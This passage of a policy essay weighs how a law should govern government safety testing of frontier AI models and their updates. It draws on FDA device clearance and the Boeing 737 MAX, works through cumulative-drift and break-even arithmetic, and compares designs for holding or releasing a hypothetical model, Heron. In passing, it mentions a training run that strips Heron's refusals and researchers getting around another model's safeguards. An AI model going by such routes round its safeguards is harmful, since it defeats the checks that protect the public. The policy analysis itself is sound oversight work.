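OpenAI's blueprint calls for "clear thresholds" for deciding when a later version needs another CAISI evaluation, but proposes none. A high threshold would let more changes through unexamined, while a low one would require more testers and could leave CAISI too busy to finish its tests.

Anthropic proposes a qualitative test for which models need a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. A developer would have to publish one before or when it made a model generally available if the model was "materially more capable" in one of four risk areas than any model it had already deployed, or if it had "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. The four areas are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could increase the other risks.

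This test decides when a developer must publish. If a law also used it to decide when a government must retest, a series of small improvements could avoid triggering the capability part, because each new version would be compared with the most capable one already deployed. The safeguards part is harder to avoid this way, since an older model of similar capability can still serve as the comparison. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would also have to cover material changes since the previous report, so a gradual increase in capability should eventually appear there.

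"Materially" would need a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a similar problem with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after it passed.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act, has the most detailed test for when a model update needs further review. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models keep a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if that explanation no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing power when the model answers. If a deliberate change is the reason, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change, though it may reuse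 earlier work that still applies.

A "similarly safe or safer" model gets lighter treatment, such as an exemption from the usual six-monthly report update. To qualify for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
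- The developer knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. A model that qualified only by comparison cannot serve as the reference for the next one, which prevents a long chain of comparisons. The developer must know the reference model well and allow a safety margin for measurement errors. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

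The one gap is that a model already on the market when the Code was published can be a reference without a full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This will matter less as new models improve, because a model that scores well above its reference cannot use the lighter route. But the developer makes all these judgments itself, and meeting the test relieves it of its own duties rather than of a government examination.

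The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a transparency report for new models and for models with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting users train the model further. Commerce Department officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to write more precise criteria.

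These examples cover new access better than they cover retraining. A brief training run that removed Heron's refusals would not obviously change how the developer deployed it, although officials might treat the result as a new model.

### Thirty days for a changed medical device

The FDA has run an expedited track for changed medical devices since 1998. Many devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This usually takes much less evidence than full approval, for which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

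Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a change to a medical device needs a new submission only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The manufacturer makes the first assessment and must keep records that an inspector can ask to see. It must also consider unintended effects, since a new way of sterilising a device, for instance, might damage its materials. Separate guidance covers software changes.

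A change intended to make a device significantly safer also needs a new submission. AI updates may need a different rule, because an attack on a hosted model can spread within hours. A law could let a developer add a filter immediately if the existing safeguards stayed in place, and have CAISI test the filter afterwards.

When a device change does need clearance, the manufacturer may be able to use a faster route. FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019) sets a review target of 30 days instead of the usual 90. To qualify, the manufacturer must be changing its own device. If the change needs performance data, there must be a well-established way to test it, and officials must be able to review the results in summary form.

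Until 2019 the FDA generally excluded changes to a device's intended use or basic technology from faster review. It now asks mainly whether reliable tests exist, so a fairly large change can qualify if its effects are easy to measure. The same approach would suit AI updates. CAISI could quickly check a new filter against a standard set of attacks, but it should not rush a small update that gave a model a new ability nobody knew how to test.

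If a submission does not qualify for the special route, the FDA moves it to ordinary review and explains why. The days already spent count towards the 90-day deadline. But the FDA often refuses the submission because it lacks the complete test reports that ordinary review requires. An AI developer could avoid that delay by having its full test results ready when it applies for the faster track.

### Approving future changes in advance

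Some AI devices change too often even for a 30-day review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit its planned updates along with the original device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan, or one that fails the tests set in it, needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

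A manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it every few months on scans from new machines, and release each version only if it missed no more strokes than the original. The software's purpose stays the same, and the manufacturer knows in advance what would count as a failure.

Heron's developer could use such a plan for regular filter updates, with an agreed set of attacks that every version must block. A plan for retraining Heron itself would be much harder to write, because a general-purpose model can acquire unplanned abilities, and tests chosen in March may not detect a skill that appears in August.

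### Recalled devices and their successors

A device cleared by comparison with an earlier one can inherit the earlier device's faults. In 2023 Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on the FDA's most serious class of recall, which covers faults that could cause serious injury or death. Devices were 6.4 times as likely to face such a recall if their predicates, the earlier devices they were compared with, had faced one (uncertainty range 3.6 to 11.4).

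A new device and its predicate may both be recalled often because the new device copied the predicate's fault. Another possible explanation is that the two are usually the same kind of device, and some kinds, such as those that keep patients breathing, are more likely than others to cause serious harm when they fail.

An older study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues is weaker evidence against the 510(k) route. They examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k), compared with 19% for devices that had gone through full approval. But far more devices use 510(k), so these shares do not show that a cleared device is more likely to be recalled than an approved one.

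Metal-on-metal hips show how a long chain of comparisons can go wrong. The FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The metal parts could wear against each other and release debris that damaged the surrounding tissue. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the implant's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades.

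The last device in such a chain may have little in common with the first, even if each device closely resembles the one before it. In 2016 the FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

To keep small changes from adding up unchecked, the FDA's 1997 guidance told manufacturers to compare each changed device with their most recently cleared version, not with a later version they had changed without clearance. The FDA later replaced that guidance but kept the principle. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices* adds that manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together. The trade magazine ODT's *Regulatory Perspectives* calls the danger of looking at each change alone "device creep".

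That rule would not have stopped the drift in hip implants, because the FDA had cleared devices in the chain by comparing them with other devices. CAISI should compare an AI model update with the last version it tested fully, not with one that passed only a quick comparison.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers can also get a new version approved as a change to an older design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017 it certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to that design, so the review focused on what had changed, and some unchanged parts were allowed to meet older standards.

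The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, using a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail's control surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not fully update the safety analysis it had given the FAA. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

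A full review of a new design might have missed the danger too. Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would respond quickly to the software, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become. But an international panel of aviation authorities examined the certification in 2019 and recommended assessing each change for its effect on the whole aircraft. An AI tester would likewise need to assess a new tool together with the model that uses it, because the tool's danger depends on the model's abilities and safeguards.

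Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the differences small. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. An AI developer that could save 25 days by calling an update minor would have a similar reason to understate the change, so CAISI should be able to overrule the developer.

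### Ten updates of 5%

Suppose CAISI fully tests Heron and gives it a score of 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous cyber skills. The law lets an update use the expedited track if it raises the score by no more than 5% over the previous version. The developer then releases ten updates, each at the limit:

1.05¹⁰ = 1.629

| Version | Score | Rise over previous version | Rise over last fully tested version |
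|---|---|---|---|
| Original Heron | 40.0 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 42.0 | 5% | 5% |
| Update 2 | 44.1 | 5% | 10% |
| Update 5 | 51.1 | 5% | 28% |
| Update 10 | 65.2 | 5% | 63% |

Every update qualifies for faster review, yet the tenth scores about 63% higher than the only version CAISI has fully tested. Ten ordinary improvements would produce this gap even if the developer never meant to avoid a full review.

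Comparing each update with the last fully tested version solves the problem. Update 1 would still qualify for faster review, but update 2 would exceed the limit and need a full review. If update 2 passed, its score of 44.1 would become the new baseline.

This would mean a full review for every second update of that size. Congress could reduce the number of full reviews by setting a higher limit on the total rise. With a limit of 15%, every third update would need one, and with 20%, every fourth. Users could keep using the previous version during the review, so the delay would affect them less than a delay to an entirely new model. CAISI would have to choose the limit based on how much extra skill would be dangerous, since a 5% rise may be trivial on one test and serious on another.

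The total should also include other kinds of changes. Suppose three separate updates made Heron slightly better at hacking, gave it a search tool and loosened its filter. Each might look minor by itself, but the third version would be a more capable model with access to more information and weaker protection. CAISI should test that version against the original. It could also require a full review at least once a year, in case the triggers missed something.

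### Deciding which updates qualify

The developer is the first to know what it has changed, so it should make the initial assessment, as device manufacturers do. It could give CAISI access to the new version, that version's scores on a short set of tests chosen by CAISI, and a list of every change since the last full test. CAISI would then have five working days to check the results or move the update to full review. Those days would count towards the longer deadline, as they do under the FDA's special route.

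Developers should only have to record very small changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions. CAISI could inspect a random sample of these records and retest some of the versions, so that developers could not assume their classification of a change would go unchecked. Developers of hosted models should also keep the last fully tested version ready to restore, though this safeguard would not work for open-weight models.

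CAISI might sometimes miss even the five-day deadline. If the law then allowed the developer to release the update, later updates should still be compared with the last version that CAISI had fully tested. Otherwise, they would be compared with a version that nobody had examined.

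## Arguments for and against release when time runs out

If CAISI misses a deadline, the law can either allow release or make the developer wait. People who favour release mostly worry that officials will never finish the review, while opponents worry that testers will run out of time to catch a dangerous model.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, makes a detailed case for release in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but objects that President Trump's scheme depends on officials' discretion. She wants a maximum review period with "a default to release at expiration". Officials who wanted to hold a model for longer would have to invoke a defined legal power and state their grounds.

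Under her plan, each review would end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons based on published standards, and the developer could appeal to another government authority.

De Mooy's proposal is less absolute than "release at expiration" sounds. On day 30, officials could have ordered a 14-day delay for Heron's biology tests if they explained why, and the model would have been released by default only if they did nothing. But De Mooy does not specify how long a delay could last or whether officials could order a second one. Without those limits, officials could extend the review indefinitely.

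### Delay as political leverage

The political argument for automatic release is that officials who can hold a model back indefinitely can demand something in return for allowing its release, and sooner or later some of them will. A fixed release date would take away that bargaining power.

Loesel (2026) argues for the first two steps in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute. He writes that an administration might start by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. His example is China, which has required public generative AI services to register since 2023. Regulators there began withholding approval until a model's ideology satisfied them, which turned registration into licensing.

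China is a weak guide to what American officials could do, because American companies can sue their government before independent judges. The events of summer 2026 are more relevant. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The centre-left Center for American Progress also considers the arrangement effectively a licensing system. Londoño does not identify any political favour officials demanded from Anthropic or OpenAI, though one agreed in private talks would be hard to discover.

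The third step is the weakest, because a release date removes only one source of pressure. Londoño acknowledges that the administration could still use export controls or label a company a supply-chain risk. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a test came back "flashing red", national security officials would act whether or not a law specifically allowed it, and the major developers would cooperate.

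A release date would still help because officials could no longer block a model by doing nothing. To protect developers more fully from political pressure, Congress would also have to limit the other powers, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks.

### The cost of waiting

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, was about to join OpenAI when he wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. He also thinks the public gets the defensive benefits of AI only if many people can use it, and that developers need large-scale use to improve their safeguards.

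The lost revenue is a cost to the developer, but part of it goes to competitors. A customer who cannot buy Heron may buy another company's model, and the public then loses only the difference in value between the two.

A review may also cause little delay while the developer is still preparing its launch. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, said that cutting the period from 90 days to 30 let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". Mowshowitz quotes him in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* and adds that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. If Sacks is right, most of the delay comes from reviews that overrun.

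Ball's point about defenders is stronger when a hold denies access to everyone. Mowshowitz warns that running the government's 30 days before trusted partners get access could shut out the British institute, the independent evaluator METR, and security teams at Google and Microsoft. But officials could fix this by giving vetted defenders access earlier, whereas general release would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

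The Fable case partly supports his point about safeguards, because Amazon researchers found a way around them despite extensive testing before launch. Wider use can reveal such gaps, but the developer can close them only if it still controls the model.

### Making officials give reasons

Ball also argues that officials without a safety standard will answer "no" every time a developer asks to release a model. If models could be released by default when the review period ended without a decision, officials would have to identify something wrong with a model to hold it back, and could not do so just because they had failed to write a standard.

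Londoño expects a process set by statute to provide public reasons and a chance to appeal. He notes that in the Fable case, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

But that case also shows the limit of the argument, because the Commerce Department did act and its letter still gave no specific details of the danger. De Mooy's requirement for written reasons would make officials explain themselves, and Congress could adopt it without automatic release. Automatic release would let officials avoid explaining why a model was released, and courts might have no decision to review, as with Verizon's petition.

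### Harm that nobody can reverse

The main argument against automatic release is that testing may be the last chance to prevent some harms. For example, making a developer pay after a biological attack would not undo the attack. Khan, who also raises an objection about CAISI's capacity, writes that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic".

OpenAI would keep developers accountable for severe harms and opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. "Without penalty" therefore probably means the government could not punish a developer for releasing on the deadline, but victims could still sue. The threat of a lawsuit might make a developer more careful before release. It would deter less if the damage could exceed everything the company owned, because the company could not pay the rest.

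Some in government have favoured withholding release by default. Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, quotes the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett as saying in May that models might be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June did not require such proof.

Some people who worry about AI do not oppose a deadline. Mowshowitz finds it hard to object to a test that is "time-boxed" and cannot by itself block a release. He thinks the test would help developers, and he expects officials to respond if the result is really alarming. That expectation is less reassuring if time runs out before the test produces a result.

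The argument that release could cause irreversible harm is strongest when a developer publishes the model's weights. Khan points out that the developer then cannot even observe incidents. But delay can cause irreversible harm too. For example, patients might die if attackers shut down a hospital using a flaw that defenders would have found had they received a new model two weeks earlier.

### Slow tests, false reassurance and defensive refusals

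Automatic release also gives a developer that expects a bad result a reason to slow the test. Pausing the clock for delays the developer causes would remove most of the benefit of stalling, but testers would still have to notice subtler obstruction, such as a developer sending thousands of pages of unhelpful documents.

A developer may also want the test finished for commercial reasons. Ball expects large companies would avoid AI developers without a safety certificate and that insurers would be reluctant to cover them. A developer with an unfinished government test might face the same problems, provided customers could tell.

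De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage developers to take part by letting them say their models had "successfully completed" the 30-day review. A developer might make that claim on day 31 even if some required tests were unfinished, and a hospital could easily take it to mean that the government had found the model safe. The law could prevent this by allowing the claim only when every required test was finished, and by requiring CAISI to publish which models qualified. Some people would still assume that the government would never allow the release of a dangerous model.

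Automatic approval can also hurt developers if the agency has a veto. An official with half-finished results on day 29 may refuse the licence to avoid blame for a disaster. California did something similar when it denied the irrigation districts' requests just before its one-year deadline. The developer could appeal, but that might take longer than finishing the tests. This could not happen under OpenAI's blueprint, which gives CAISI no veto.

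### A break-even test

Suppose Heron's 30 days are over and the testers want *t* more. Let *q* be the chance that the remaining tests avert a harm, *L* the cost of that harm, and *D* the cost of a day's delay. Holding Heron is worth it if:

q × L > D × t

The two sides are equal at the break-even chance, *q* = *D* × *t* ÷ *L*. For illustration, if delay costs $20 million a day and the tests take 14 more days, the delay costs $280 million.

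| Cost of the harm | Chance of averting it needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 28% |
| $10 billion | 2.8% |
| $100 billion | 0.28% |

The smallest harm in the table matches the damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft uses the same figure. To justify a two-week hold for a harm of that size, the tests would need a better than 1 in 4 chance of preventing it. For a $100 billion harm, a chance of about 1 in 360 would be enough.

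The chance *q* is much smaller than the chance that Heron is dangerous, because several things must all be true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron has a serious danger the testers have not yet confirmed, and a 50% chance that two more weeks would reveal it. Suppose also that someone would then act effectively 80% of the time, and that without action the danger would lead to the harm within a year 25% of the time:

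0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.02

A 2% chance justifies the delay for a $100 billion harm but not for a $10 billion one.

That calculation fits published weights, because nobody could act on the finding after release. If Heron ran only on its developer's computers, testing could continue after release and the developer could switch the model off on day 44. Delaying release would then prevent only the harm from help that users would have obtained in those 14 days. If users were equally likely to obtain such help on any day of the year, *q* would fall to 2% × 14 ÷ 365, or about 0.08%. That is too low to justify the delay even for a $100 billion harm. The real figure would probably be higher, because a malicious user who expected a shutdown would hurry.

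Under the same formula, the reason a test is late also matters. A hidden danger is more likely if Heron's early biology answers worried the specialists than if the test is late because a computer broke. A law that treats all unfinished tests alike ignores what the testers have already learned.

### What the calculation leaves out

The test adds up harms regardless of who bears them. Delay mainly harms the developer and its customers, while a biological attack could kill people who had never used the model. Someone who thinks a company has no right to impose that risk on strangers could oppose a release that passed the test.

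The break-even calculation also fails for the largest harms. If *L* were $100 trillion, the break-even chance would be 0.00028%, or about three in a million. No tester could distinguish that chance from zero, and almost any doubt would justify another two weeks. After a hold, *q* should fall if the new results are reassuring, so testers who ask for more time should have to show what they still expect to learn.

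The cost of a day's delay also changes. It may be almost nothing in the first few days, if the developer is still fixing its website, but could be far more than $20 million in the week a competitor launches. The two sides also have opposite reasons to exaggerate. The developer knows most about *D* and benefits from a high figure, while the testers know most about *q* and may want more time.

The formula also omits political leverage. An official with the power to hold Heron for good reasons could use the same power to hold another model and extract a favour. The harm would fall on other developers and later models, so the figures for Heron would not include it.

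### Four designs between release and refusal

A law could give Heron's specialists their two extra weeks without allowing an open-ended review. The table compares four ways to write such a law, assuming the agency uses the power it has.

| Design | What happens to Heron from day 31 to day 44 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoned extension | Nobody new gets access | Testers can finish before release | The law still needs a default for the end of the extension |
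| Release to limited users | Vetted users get hosted access | Defenders can start work | Someone must choose the users |
| Release with power to recall | Everyone can use it | No delay if the model proves safe | Does not work for published weights |
| Court order to hold | Nobody new gets access if the judge agrees | An outsider checks the reasons | The agency must argue from unfinished tests |

A 15-day version of the time-limited extension Khan suggests would cost at most $300 million at the illustrative rate and would be just long enough for Heron. But extensions can become routine, as they have in the European Commission's in-depth merger reviews. If testers had to name the result that worried them, it would be harder to extend a review merely because they were busy.

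Limited release reduces the safety risk but gives officials more room for favouritism. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations have early access to frontier models, with no published rules on who qualifies. Mowshowitz writes that the government vetoed some additions to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected partners access to its Mythos model. He quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who notes that the president's order sets no firm deadline for officials' input on which partners get a model. Ball thinks a long period of narrow access would concentrate power and undermine investment, because nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved companies. A limited release would therefore need published eligibility rules and an end date.

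A recall power lets the public use the model while testing continues. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a July bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

Recalls are expensive because customers may already depend on the model, as Anthropic's customers found in June. But the government would need a recall only if the later tests found a danger, which has a 10% chance of happening in the example (20% × 50%). Even if a recall cost $1 billion, its expected cost would be $100 million, compared with a certain $280 million for waiting. These figures leave out any harm done before the recall, so releasing first is better only when two weeks of public use are unlikely to do great damage.

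Requiring a court order would make the agency justify the hold to someone outside the government's testing programme. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the Commerce Department to make a detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

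The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft would not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. In the break-even test's terms, the judge would have to count *D* × *t* but would not have to count *q* × *L*. A judge who had just found an imminent catastrophic risk would be unlikely to ignore it, but the wording could still matter in a close case.

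A short hold needs a lower standard of evidence than a ban, because the agency is asking for time to find out whether the model is dangerous. Congress could let a judge grant up to 14 days if the agency identified a worrying result, listed the remaining tests and gave a finishing date. The judge would weigh the harm the model might cause against the harm from delaying its release. The temporary remedy that Anthropic proposed in June could apply until the judge rules.

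American free-speech law may push Congress towards fixed review windows with deemed approval. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports restricting dangerous models but warns that a licensing system could face First Amendment challenges. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. It is unsettled whether judges would treat a model's release as speech, and they might decide differently for published weights than for hosted access.

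Congress could also combine the designs. For a hosted model, it could allow release on day 31, require testing to continue and give the agency the power to recall the model. For published weights, it could allow one extension and then require a court order for any further hold. A developer in a hurry could offer hosted access first and publish the weights after testing ended.
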